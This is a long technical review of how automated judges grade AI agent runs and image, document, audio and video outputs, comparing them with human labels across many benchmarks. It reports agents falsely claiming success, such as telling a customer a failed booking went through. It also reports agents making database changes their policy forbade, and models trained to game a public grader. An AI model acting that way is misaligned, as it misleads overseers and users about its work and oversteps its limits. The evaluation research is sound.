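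The choice of judge can change an agent's benchmark score. On WebVoyager's tasks, an agent using GPT-5 scored 90.6% with the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% with the Universal Verifier. Given the two judges' typical errors, the true success rate may well lie between these scores.

**The human labels contained errors too.** Rosset and colleagues had an expert review 30 finished runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successes, and the expert rejected 8. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. If the labels were wrong at a similar rate across the whole benchmark, the judges' real precision would be lower than the table shows, because some of the runs they were credited for passing were failures. The rules would look better, because some of the "successes" they rejected were also failures. However,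 one expert's review of 30 runs is too little evidence to correct the published numbers.

In the second test set, annotators gave their own verdicts, then read the Universal Verifier's reasoning and could change their minds. They changed 34 outcome labels (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had passed a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche because the agent had set all the right filters, but changed the label after noticing a cheaper car in the results.

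That change was clearly a correction, but a person who reads a well-argued wrong verdict can also abandon a correct one. The annotators' kappa with the judge rose from 0.39 to 0.63 after they read its reasoning, so only the first figure measures independent agreement.

### A consistent judge that was usually wrong about failures

Im used four graders on the same 2,160 runs of τ²-Bench's airline and retail tasks. The runs covered 90 tasks, two agent models and four levels of safeguard, with three attempts at each combination. The graders were:

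- τ²-Bench's own grader, which compares the end state and actions with the reference
- a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which read the conversation and the tool calls
- the same judge with the company's policy document added
- a simple rule that needs no model: if the task called for a change to the database, the agent must have made one, and if it didn't, the agent must have made none.

When Im ran the judge twice on the same log, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with τ²-Bench's grader on only 56.2% of runs. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the grader failed, and failed only 17 that the grader passed.

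These counts give a kappa of 0.07, so the agreement nearly disappears after correcting for chance. The judge's consistency is also less impressive because it passed about 95% of runs, and two calls that passed runs at random at that rate would match about 90% of the time. A judge that passed every run would always match itself but detect no failures. Measuring correctness requires comparing the judge's verdicts with those from another source, because repeated calls measure only consistency.

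To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague each labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the graders' verdicts, then resolved their disagreements. They recorded whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. In 11 runs the agent had made a change it should have refused, such as cancelling a reservation when the policy didn't allow it. These conversations often ended politely, and the judge passed all 11, whether or not it had been given the policy. Im then gave the judge the full logs and tried two larger models.

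| Grader | Agrees with people on whether the agent handled the request | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
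| τ²-Bench's own grader | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

Passing every run would have agreed with people 56.8% of the time, so the GPT-4.1 judges barely improved on no judge at all.

The rule was certain to catch all 11 forbidden changes, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if the agent had made a change where the task called for none, which is exactly what the rule checks. A fairer test is all 53 runs in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule caught 24 of these and the original judge 8. Most of the rule's misses were runs where the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one, or made it at the wrong time. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, but it also failed more of the correct runs than the rule did. To use the rule, someone has to state in advance whether each request should lead to a change. For a live service that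 takes some work, though far less than specifying the whole end state.

The policy document made GPT-5.6 Sol much too strict by Im's standard, but some of the 40 rejected runs may have contained real breaches. The human labelers forgave missteps that the agent had corrected by the end of the conversation, while a model that reads the policy literally might not. Cao and colleagues' review of τ-bench runs showed that a correct end state can hide such breaches. The people in Im's study also found policy the hardest of the three questions, with a kappa of only 0.31, so "Did the agent follow the policy?" may be too vague a question for both people and models.

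Im's judges all came from one company, and both annotators worked for the same employer. The exact percentages may not carry over to other services, but the gap between 98.2% and 56.2% is far too large to come from random variation between calls.

### Fluent claims of success

An agent can claim success after a failed run, as in the first section's example, where the agent never sent the memo. Advani (2026) calls such runs false successes in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. Of 1,730 failed τ²-Bench runs, 616 (36%) were false successes. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result.

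Advani asked five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, to tell false successes from real ones. The judges were measured by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real one. No judge exceeded 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5, under any of five prompts or with the full task specification. Judges scored runs that used phrases such as "has been successfully updated" 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, whatever the agent had done.

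Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident language as evidence. But judges scored no higher than 0.65 when Advani removed the closing message, so they must also have been missing evidence elsewhere in the log or giving too much credit to what the agent wrote earlier. The test was also unusually hard because Advani had selected the false successes by their confident wording.

A simple classifier that counts words and phrases reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Unlike the judges, it was trained on runs with known outcomes from the same benchmark, so using it elsewhere would require new labelled runs.

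Advani reports an even lower AUROC, 0.54, for judges on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone and web apps. The test compared false successes with runs in which the agent admitted failure, so the right verdict was "not completed" for every run. Even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5, so the low figure doesn't show that judges miss failures.

Lù and colleagues found the same weakness in individual logs. In one run, the agent failed several times to filter a list, then wrote that it had applied the filter, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge reported a purchase. Removing both the screenshots and the text outline of the page lowered GPT-4o mini's precision only from 62.1% to 60.7%, so the judge apparently relied mostly on the agent's own account.

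Checking a log for error messages misses many failed runs. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) reports that a rule using only the status of each step flagged 57% of 44 failed runs in one set and 31% of 29 τ-bench retail failures. A judge with a rubric flagged all 44 and 24 of the 29. However, every run was a failure, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

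In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) present RubricForge, which rewrites a judge's rubric to make the judge less likely to give runs too much credit. They start with a general rubric and show a model the runs that the judge got wrong. The model proposes a revision, and the version that agrees best with the known outcomes on a separate set of runs becomes the final rubric. They tested the method on 62 τ-bench runs, 52 of which had failed.

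| Rubric for the same 7-billion-parameter judge | Failed runs passed, of 52 | Successful runs passed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| General rubric | 9 | 2 |
| General rubric plus four graded examples | 17 | 3 |
| RubricForge | 6 | 2 |

The agent wrote fluently in all three failures that only RubricForge caught. In one, the booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't match the amount due, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded.

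Quinn and colleagues describe the drop in false passes from 9 to 6 as roughly half, but it is a third, and the difference in overall agreement between the two rubrics isn't statistically significant. On WebShop, an online-shopping benchmark, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. The researchers argue that false passes matter most, because a false pass can put a broken agent into service while a false fail only leads to a retry. That may be true for a company that tests agents before release. It is still a poor defence of this judge, because a judge that failed every run would have no false passes, and this one missed eight of the ten real successes.

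### When one log gets several scores

Im's judge almost never changed its verdict, but some judges do. When Shi and colleagues gave Scale AI's production judge three identical copies of one piece of work, it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. A programmatic grader gave all three copies the same score. The example doesn't show how often this kind of variation happens.

Rubrics can be another source of variation. When Rosset and colleagues ran the Universal Verifier repeatedly with the same prompts, its agreement with people ranged from a kappa of 0.64 to 0.71, because the model wrote slightly different rubrics each time. A benchmark can avoid this by storing one rubric per task and using it for every agent.

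All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small differences between a judge's readings of the same run. In *SkillForgeBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a judge score the same 50 runs twice against fixed rubrics. Only 3.3% of the 941 decisions changed, but each run had about 19 decisions, so if the changes were independent, about 47% of runs would contain at least one (1 − 0.967¹⁹). The share of runs that met every process criterion fell from 26% to 20% between the two readings. On a leaderboard, readers might easily mistake that drop for a difference between agents.

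### What made SkillForgeBench's judge more reliable

SkillForgeBench is the best evidence so far that language-model judges can match people. Its 842 tasks are based on "skills" (written procedures for agents), and its rubrics cover both the finished work and how the agent did it. The judge agreed with human judgments on 96% of the 941 decisions, with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.91, which is about as often as it agreed with its own repeated judgments.

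The 96% isn't directly comparable with Im's 56.2%, because it counts single criteria rather than whole runs. The whole-run totals were also close, with people finding that Claude Opus 4.8 had met every criterion for the finished work in 54% of the 50 runs and the judge's two readings giving 52% and 56%.

Several conditions favoured this judge:

- **Narrow questions.** Two experts split each draft rubric into single requirements and wrote out what would count as a pass or a fail.
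- **Access to the work.** The judge could inspect the final files as well as the log, so it didn't have to accept the agent's description of them.
- **A strong model.** The judge was GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, running in the Codex scaffold. Im's main judge was a much smaller model from 2025.

Li and colleagues didn't vary these conditions one at a time, so their study can't show which mattered most, but the other studies give some indication. A stronger model clearly helps, but in Rosset and colleagues' comparison, using one with the same design mainly led to fewer false passes and more false fails. Adding background material seems to help little. Im's judges gained little or nothing from the policy, Advani's remained poor with the full task specification, and graded examples made Quinn and colleagues' judge worse. A checklist isn't enough by itself either, since one of Advani's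 five prompts listed specific points to verify. The most promising combination seems to be a capable model with questions written for the particular task and direct access to the evidence that answers them.

Even under these conditions, the absolute score depended on the judge. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 regrade the same runs by three agents. The ranking stayed the same, but Opus 4.8's share of runs with fully correct work fell from 52% to 30%. The human figure of 54% suggests that Sonnet 5.5 was too strict. Without human labels, a developer would have had no way to tell which number to publish. (The section on accuracy rates covers how to correct a score for a judge's known errors.)

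A judge should also decide as little as possible. Shi and colleagues recommend using programs to check criteria that need an exact answer and leaving the rest to the judge. Im suggests using the rule about database changes alongside a judge, but didn't test a combined verdict. In the sales task, a program can check that the memo reached the director and that no customer received an email. The judge can then compare the memo with the spreadsheet and decide, one question at a time, whether the memo explains the quarter's sales and whether it draws any conclusion that the orders don't support.

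## How images, documents, audio and video are graded automatically

The sales director's memo has no single correct form. One agent might draw the monthly sales as bars and another as a line, and the director might be happy with either. A model memo shows only one good result, so a grader can't treat every difference from it as a mistake. The same problem arises with web pages in *RefCraft* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks agents to build pages that borrow features from existing ones, such as the colours of one and the layout of another. Many different pages could satisfy each request, so the benchmark splits each request into separate requirements instead of storing one correct page.

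Five kinds of automatic grader are common for such work. The last in the table, a multimodal judge, is a language model that also accepts images, audio or video.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference file | large differences from the reference | whether a difference matters |
| Object detector | presence, number, colour and position of familiar objects | unfamiliar or oddly drawn objects, and most visible defects |
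| List of yes-or-no questions | whatever the questions ask about | anything no question covers |
| Programmatic check on the file or page | exact values, page length, whether a button works | whether the result looks right |
| Multimodal judge with a rubric | layout, legibility, meaning | formulas, behaviour, and anything missing from its input |

### Similarity to a reference file

The oldest similarity measures compare pixels. *Charts Are Not Images* (2025), a study of chart editing, uses several, including the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

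PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared difference between matching pixels)

Here 255 is the largest possible difference, and a higher result means the images are more alike. Suppose the reference chart has three black bars that cover 15% of a white picture. If an agent draws September's bar too tall, blackening another 0.5% of the picture, its chart scores 23. If it draws every bar correctly but in mid-grey, its chart scores only 14, so the chart with the wrong data gets the higher score.

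Another pixel measure, SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and local structure. It is closer to how people perceive images, but the score still drops when shapes differ or move. Embedding measures are more tolerant of such differences. They use a model to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compare the lists. One such model is CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. *Personalization as Inverse Planning* (2026) applies SSIM and CLIP to whole slides, alongside a judge that works without a reference.

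Neither SSIM nor CLIP similarity is a good guide to whether an image's content is right. *IGenBench* (2026) compared infographics from ten models with human-made references and checked their content with a list of questions. Across 7,096 comparisons, SSIM had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with accuracy on the questions. CLIP did somewhat better, but two models with the same average CLIP similarity, 0.80, differed by more than 55 points in accuracy.

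Extracting the content and comparing that often works better than scoring the similarity of whole images. *VisCodeBench* (2026) matches the data points shown in two charts, and *DiagramEval* (2025) compares diagrams as graphs of connected parts, so a different layout or set of icons matters less. For interactive charts, *Beyond Static Charts* (2026) first brings up the required state, such as a pop-up label, then reads the text. A wrong value in that label would hardly change a similarity score for the whole image.

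Extraction also misses some flaws. *GDRO* (2026) describes image models that learned to draw text so large that text-reading software gave it a perfect score, while the rest of the picture lost detail. But human graders aren't always more reliable. In *VisCodeBench*, experts rated pairs of charts as more alike than the data comparison did, because they couldn't see small errors in dense plots.

### How GenEval's detector scores an image

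If the instructions state simple facts about a picture, a grader can check them without a reference picture. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, did this for models that draw images from written prompts. GenEval has 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of three dogs", in six categories: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and two objects with different colours. The grader works as follows:

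1. An object detector outlines every object it recognises and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. It learned 80 kinds of everyday object from COCO, a collection of labelled photographs.
2. The grader discards objects with a confidence below 0.3. For counting prompts it uses 0.9, because the detector tended to report too many doubtful objects when there were several of the same kind.
3. For counting, the number of remaining objects must equal the number in the prompt.
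4. For position, the grader compares the centres of the boxes around the two objects. They must be a minimum distance apart, since image models often draw objects that overlap.
5. For colour, it cuts out each object, replaces the background with grey, and has CLIP choose the best match from a list of colours.
6. The image passes only if every stated fact is correct. The final score averages the pass rates of the six categories.

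Ghosh and colleagues tested their detector-based grader on 1,200 images, each labelled by five people. The grader agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five people gave the same verdict, the grader agreed with them 91% of the time. A simpler grader, which used CLIP to measure how well the image matched the prompt, agreed with the annotators on 80% of all images and 87% of the unanimous ones. The detector-based grader's advantage was largest in counting, at 22 percentage points.

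The detector also had known weaknesses. Background showing through a hole in an object could cause errors in the colour check. The detector could merge overlapping objects of the same kind into one, and it often failed on clip art because it had been trained on photographs.

### How the error reached 17.7 points

Two years later, *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the grader still matched human judgment. Three people labelled each image from eight models, and the majority label counted. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

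| Image model | GenEval score | Human score | Human score minus GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 |

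The 17.7-point error is the worst case. The average error across the last four rows is 11.9 points, although the paper's text gives 11.0. Either figure is far larger than the gains of 2 to 3 points that papers often report over earlier models. The error also changed the ranking, with Gemini first among human raters but third under the detector. GenEval failed 24.6% of Gemini's images, while people rejected only 6.9%, so at least seven in ten of the images GenEval failed were graded wrongly.

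Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to "benchmark drift", meaning that the detector stayed the same as image models changed. COCO's photographs usually show a dining table from above, with chairs or people around it. When Bagel drew one differently, the detector labelled it a bench. The position rule has a similar problem with "a suitcase under a table", because the two boxes overlap even when the picture is correct.

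Some of the gap would have appeared even if the detector had stayed equally reliable. If it passes 83% of correct images and fails 83% of wrong ones, in line with its agreement at release, a model with a true score of 42.5% would get slightly more false passes than false fails, and its GenEval score would be about 45%. A model with a true score of 93.1% produces few wrong images, so false fails would far outnumber false passes, and its GenEval score would be about 78%, nearly 15 points too low. A grader that was accurate enough for weak models can therefore badly underrate strong ones.

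This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini and Qwen-Image have almost the same human score, yet GenEval underrates Gemini by nearly 7 points more. It must therefore grade Gemini's images less accurately. Kamath and colleagues also tested three successive versions of a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) as graders on their new benchmark. Each version separated right images from wrong ones well for image models that were already out, but less well for those released later. They measured this by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of correct images. Replacing the detector with a newer kind of grader therefore only postpones the problem, unless someone keeps checking its grades against human judgments.

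Developers can also train models on a public grader. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) studied a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with rewards for passing GenEval's detector, which raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. The study compared one image from this version with the best of 16 from the original, chosen by a vision-language model. People found the trained version 5.5 points better. A similar detector showed about twice that difference, mainly because it missed more of the original model's correct images, while a vision-language judge showed no difference.

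A detector trained on ordinary objects also provides little information about defects in an image. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) paired clean images with visibly flawed ones and found that several automatic scorers, including a detector, often gave both the same score.

### Breaking the prompt into questions

GenEval 2 replaces the detector with questions to a vision-language model. Each of its 800 prompts contains 3 to 10 "atoms", which are objects, numbers, attributes or relations. For example, "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven: four, white, bicycles, in front of, three, plastic and cows. Templates turn each atom into a question, and the model assigns a probability to the correct answer based on the image. The questions come from the same templates as the prompts, so they cover every atom, whereas a language model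 writing the questions can miss some.

The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, averages the probabilities p₁ to p_N in two ways:

atom score = (p₁ + … + p_N) / N

prompt score = (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The second formula, a geometric mean, penalises a single low value more heavily. Suppose the model is 95% sure of six atoms in the bicycle picture but only 10% sure of "plastic". The atom score is 0.83 and the prompt score is 0.69. A person checking the picture would fail it, so 0.69 is still generous.

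This may partly explain why Soft-TIFA's prompt scores were higher than the human scores for all eight models. Soft-TIFA gave Gemini 44.6%, while people accepted 31.0% of its images. Yet Soft-TIFA is better than a single question about the whole prompt at telling good images from bad ones (AUROC of 94.5% compared with 92.4%), so a grader can rank images well and still report a success rate that is far too high.

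Scores have risen quickly since then. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) raised one image model's prompt score from 34.2% to 71.5% with a system that checks each picture against a fixed list of requirements, then edits or redraws it. This doesn't mean that 71.5% of the pictures are correct.

Some questions are too hard for a vision-language model to answer directly. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) includes a prompt for 23 dice that add up to 131. The model directly answers easy questions, such as whether the top faces are visible, and its answers match people's 94.7% of the time. For the count and the sum, a model draws a box around each die and records its number. Another check confirms that the boxes are in the right places, and a script does the arithmetic. A person can then use the boxes to see where a wrong count came from.

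If the boxes still don't fit after several attempts, GenOlympiad removes the task from that model's score. This avoids an arbitrary verdict, but it can favour poor image models. The boxes may not fit because the objects are too small or overlap, or because the model drew illegible text or the wrong objects. If the model drew the image wrong, excluding the task removes a real failure from its average. A benchmark that withholds verdicts should therefore publish the share of outputs it scored.

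### Measuring the page and looking at it

Files and web pages contain information that an image of them doesn't show. A program can open the sales spreadsheet and check that the total is a number rather than text, or count the pages in the memo. It can also read a chart's values if the agent inserted an editable chart. But in the example log, the agent saved the chart as `chart.png`, so a program that inspects only the document's structure can confirm that it contains a picture but not what the picture shows.

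RefCraft uses both kinds of check, which Wang and colleagues call dual-track judging. Its 300 tasks have 12,082 scored criteria. Programs decide 1,540 of them from browser measurements, such as colour contrast, whether the page fits a phone screen, and whether clicking a control changes anything. They also test the page with unusual content, including a table of 300 rows and an unbroken string of 80 characters. A multimodal judge rates each of the other 10,542 criteria, which concern things like style and layout, from 0 to 3.

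The judge gets screenshots and the browser's measurements but not the page's source code. Wang and colleagues left the code out because its comments could include a claim that the page follows the requested design. Before giving a rating, the judge must write down what the request required, what the evidence shows and how the two differ.

Two failures show why RefCraft needs both tracks. Kimi K3 built a polished, working news page with one column instead of the requested two, which a grader can see in a screenshot. Grok 4.6 built a music sequencer that looked right, but the grader had to use the page to find that its save button didn't keep the user's changes.

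When Wang and colleagues gave the judge only the screenshots, it couldn't reach a verdict on 437 of 918 checks of core functions, compared with 26 under the full procedure. Among the 7,608 ordinary criteria, the number without a verdict rose from 15 to 1,987.

A judge also gave each page one overall rating, which came out 42.3 points higher than the full procedure's score. This is weaker evidence that overall ratings are too generous, because the full procedure also takes the lowest of three scores, one for all the criteria, one for the core functions and one for the use of the reference pages. For the nine models in the main results, that rule alone puts the average final score about 30 points below the average score for all the criteria.

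### What reaches the judge

A multimodal judge can grade only what the software sends it, and each step of preparing a file can remove some of its content, as with the sales memo.

**Text extraction** keeps the heading, paragraphs and tables. It drops the chart and usually the layout, so the judge can't tell that the chart covers the last paragraph. Shi and colleagues found this fault when Scale AI's judge gave a score of 0.5 to a financial memo they knew to be perfect. The software had extracted the memo's text and tables but none of its chart images.

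The judge had nevertheless marked the chart criteria as correct, while noting that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". Shi and colleagues don't explain which criteria made the memo lose the other half of its score. The missing images evidently made some marks too high and others too low, because the judge gave credit for charts it hadn't seen and the total was still far too low. When a vision model read the charts first, the score rose to 0.98. This step also caught a real mistake by a leading model, which had drawn a loss as a gain, and that memo's score fell to 0.35.

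**Page rendering** turns the document into images, which restores the chart and the layout but loses spreadsheet formulas, hidden sheets, links and animations. It can also introduce faults. If the grader's computer lacks the memo's font, a wider substitute may push the last line onto a second page, and the judge will fail a one-page memo for its length. The page edge may also cut off the right-hand columns of a wide spreadsheet.

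**Downsampling** shrinks an image to the size the judge accepts. At 150 dots per inch, an A4 page is 1,754 pixels tall and an 8-point chart label is about 17. If the software reduces the page to 768 pixels, the label shrinks to about 7 pixels and its digits to about 5, which makes a 3 and an 8 look much alike. The judge might then fail a chart for labels that a person could read easily on the original page. Sending an enlarged image of the chart along with the whole page solves this.

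**Frame sampling** has a similar effect on video. Suppose the director also wants a two-minute video summary, and the grader takes one frame every 10 seconds. A wrong figure that stays on screen for 3 seconds has a 30% chance of appearing in any of the 12 frames. The frames also contain no sound, so the grader can't tell from them whether the narration matches the pictures.

It is better to choose frames by what the criteria require. For interactive pages, RefCraft uses the criteria to determine which states to capture, clicks the controls that should produce them, and takes a screenshot of each. It allows 900 milliseconds for the page to change, so a working button could look broken if the change takes longer.

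Audio graders often work from a transcript, which keeps the words but loses the music, the tone of voice and any background noise. Word error rate is the usual measure of how well the spoken words match a script. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the script. If the narration of a 200-word script gives a total as "two hundred and fifteen" instead of "two hundred and fifty", the error rate is only 0.5%, but the total is wrong. A transcription error could also create that mistake or hide it. Programs can measure length, loudness and silence directly from the sound file, but a judge needs the audio itself to assess whether the speaker sounds natural.

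### EVIDENT's screenshots

Runs by web agents raise the same problem on a larger scale, because one log can hold dozens of screenshots. A judge that receives them all at once has to work with shrunken images, and one that receives a few at a time loses the context. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model to describe what each screenshot contains, including its text, icons, colours and photographs. The judge then compares the agent's answer with these descriptions.

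The benchmark tests whether agents saw the evidence for their answers. In one run, the agent recommended a data-analytics course on Coursera as suitable for beginners without opening the course's page. The judge must therefore decide whether the agent completed the task, whether it saw the necessary evidence, and whether that evidence supports its claims.

Nam and colleagues gave the same judge model the same runs in four forms and compared its verdicts with people's.

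| What the judge receives | Agreement, 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on each screenshot | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, shrunk | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, plus text read from earlier ones | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

The notes were at least 17 points better in every column. They helped even in the shortest runs, so the difficulty isn't only that long runs contain too many images. But the method gives the model an extra pass over every screenshot, which may explain some of the benefit.

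The judge can't recover anything that the notes leave out. In one task, an agent recommended a piece of furniture and described its round top and slim legs, which were visible in the product photo. The notes didn't mention them, and all three judge models that Nam and colleagues tried wrongly marked the answer as unsupported. A grader could reduce this risk by checking the original screenshot whenever a claim is about how something looks.

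### Checking that the grader saw the work

These checks take little time, and a developer should repeat them whenever the file format, the rendering software or the judge changes.

- **Save the judge's exact input** and have a person look at it, after any resizing. At Scale AI, a human expert verifies what the judge receives.
- **Count the parts.** Compare the number of pages, sheets, slides and images in the original file with the number that reached the judge.
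- **Ask about small details.** The judge should be able to read out the smallest chart label, the last line of the last page and the final words of a recording.
- **Grade a perfect example** and read the reasons for every lost point. Phrases such as "cannot verify" are a warning even where the judge gave full marks.
- **Remove the images and grade again.** If the score for the chart doesn't fall, the judge isn't using the chart.
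- **Change one visible fact,** such as the direction of a bar, and confirm that the right criterion fails.
- **Allow a verdict of "can't tell"** and report how often the grader uses it. RefCraft records a missing measurement as missing and doesn't count it as a pass.
- **For video, log the time of every frame** and check that the sample includes each moment the rubric asks about.

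## How often multimodal judges disagree with people

A multimodal judge that receives the complete work can still grade it wrongly. Results from published comparisons between judges and people vary widely. In one, a judge's scores for visual work had a slightly negative correlation with people's scores. In another, the judge agreed with experts almost as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Much of this variation comes from the studies' designs, especially whether the people and the judge answered the same question.

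### Scoring several kinds of output at once

*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) tests whether models return the right kinds of output as well as the right content. The benchmark has 893 prompts, each requiring one to three of five modalities: text, images, audio, video and documents. One prompt calls for a clip of crochet patterns, still images for reference, and the pronunciation of "crochet". People wrote separate criteria for each expected modality.

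A judge gives each criterion a score from 0 to 1 and sees only the output in that criterion's modality. The prompt's score, called the MMI Value, is an average of averages:

modality score = average of its criterion scores, or 0 if the output is missing

MMI Value = average of the modality scores over all expected modalities

A second measure, the Modality Presence Score, ignores the content. Precision here is the share of returned modalities that the prompt called for (extra text is never penalised), and recall is the share of expected modalities that the model returned. The score combines them as F1:

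F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the sales director asks for a written summary and a chart, and the model returns a perfect summary but no chart. The MMI Value is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. If the model had returned a chart that met none of the criteria, the MMI Value would still be 0.5, but F1 would be 1. F1 therefore shows whether a low MMI Value comes from missing work or bad work.

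In the main test, the five models' average presence scores were 15.6 to 34.9 out of 100, which left little to grade. To test the judge, Patel and colleagues gave three models tools for generating images, audio and video. This produced 1,499 outputs that both a person and the judge graded. None was a document, because the models had no tool for making one, so the criteria for documents remain untested.

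### What 70.8% agreement measures

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded one criterion at a time, and an output counted as correct only if it fully met all of them. The human graders looked at the whole response and marked each expected modality correct or incorrect, without seeing the criteria.

| Output | Agreement | Scott's pi | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 74.4% | 0.31 | 281 |
| Audio | 73.6% | 0.45 | 284 |
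| Text | 70.9% | 0.34 | 519 |
| Images | 66.5% | 0.28 | 415 |
| All | 70.8% | 0.41 | 1,499 |

Video has the highest raw agreement but a pi of only 0.31. Those two figures imply that about three quarters of all verdicts on videos went the same way, so chance alone would produce about 63% agreement, compared with close to 50% for the outputs as a whole. The overall pi of 0.41 is higher than the figures for text, images and video, and it slightly overstates agreement. Some modalities succeed more often than others, so a judge can raise the pooled figure just by passing more outputs of the kinds that usually succeed.

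The 70.8% figure compares the rubric and the judge together with the opinions of people who had no rubric, so it isn't the share of criteria that the judge applied correctly. A judge that applied every criterion perfectly would still disagree with a person who cared about something the criteria left out, or who accepted a solution the criteria didn't allow for. This is the right comparison for predicting whether users will be satisfied, but it doesn't show whether to fix the rubric or the judge.

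When Patel and colleagues let outputs pass with a lower score, agreement never rose above 73.2%, so the all-or-nothing rule isn't the main cause of the disagreement. They also read 20 disagreements of each kind. Where the judge was stricter than the person, a few cases were plain errors, such as counting a title as a paragraph, and a few were matters of taste. Most of the others showed how hard it is to write criteria that cover every good answer to an open request.

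When the judge was more lenient than people, it had sometimes misread the output, for instance by taking a 30-second recording for a 20-second one. But most of these cases involved edits to a picture or video that the user had supplied, and the result had strayed from the original. The judge had the original, so the error more likely comes from the instructions for writing the rubrics, which forbid any criterion that requires a comparison with the input. The judge could check that the sky was now pink, but no criterion covered whether the rest of the photo was unchanged. A grader for editing tasks needs to check this, just as a database check has to cover the records that should stay the same.

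The judge and the tools that made the images, audio and video all used Google models, so the judge may have favoured output from its own model family. The study also doesn't measure how often two people would agree, so some of the 29% disagreement may be ordinary differences of opinion.

### A negative correlation from 24 items

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 852 tasks built from employees' real requests to an agent at an AI start-up. A text judge grades plain text output, and a visual judge grades web pages, slides, PDFs and spreadsheets after software converts them to images. Both judges are Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they rate accuracy, relevance, depth, usefulness and communication.

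People then scored 24 text items and 24 visual items. The rank correlation in the table compares only the order of the scores. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

| | Text | Visual |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score from people | 0.476 | 0.666 |
| Mean score from the judge | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.134 | 0.303 |
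| Rank correlation | 0.79 | −0.26 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the correlation | 0.57 to 0.90 | −0.60 to 0.16 |

The interval comes from Fisher's approximation, which converts a correlation r to artanh(r). The standard error of artanh(r) is about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.22 for 24 items. For the visual items, artanh(−0.26) is −0.27, so the interval on the artanh scale runs from about −0.69 to 0.16. Converting back to correlations gives −0.60 to 0.16.

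A judge whose scores had no relationship to people's could easily produce −0.26 on 24 items, so the minus sign isn't evidence that the judge prefers worse work. If the items are typical, though, the sample is large enough to show that the visual judge matched people much less well than the text judge did, since the two intervals don't come close to overlapping. Strictness alone doesn't explain the visual judge's disagreement with people, because adding 0.17 to all its scores would correct the average but leave their order unchanged.

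When GPT-5.4 rescored the visual work in 1,428 cases, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with those of Sonnet, the visual judge. This agreement shows that the scores are reliable but not that they are valid, so a second judge is a poor substitute for a human check. Part of the agreement may also come from the range of quality in the work. The 1,428 cases came from 32 combinations of scaffold and model, some much weaker than others, and two judges can more easily agree on an order when some of the work is obviously poor.

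### Wrong answers with good explanations

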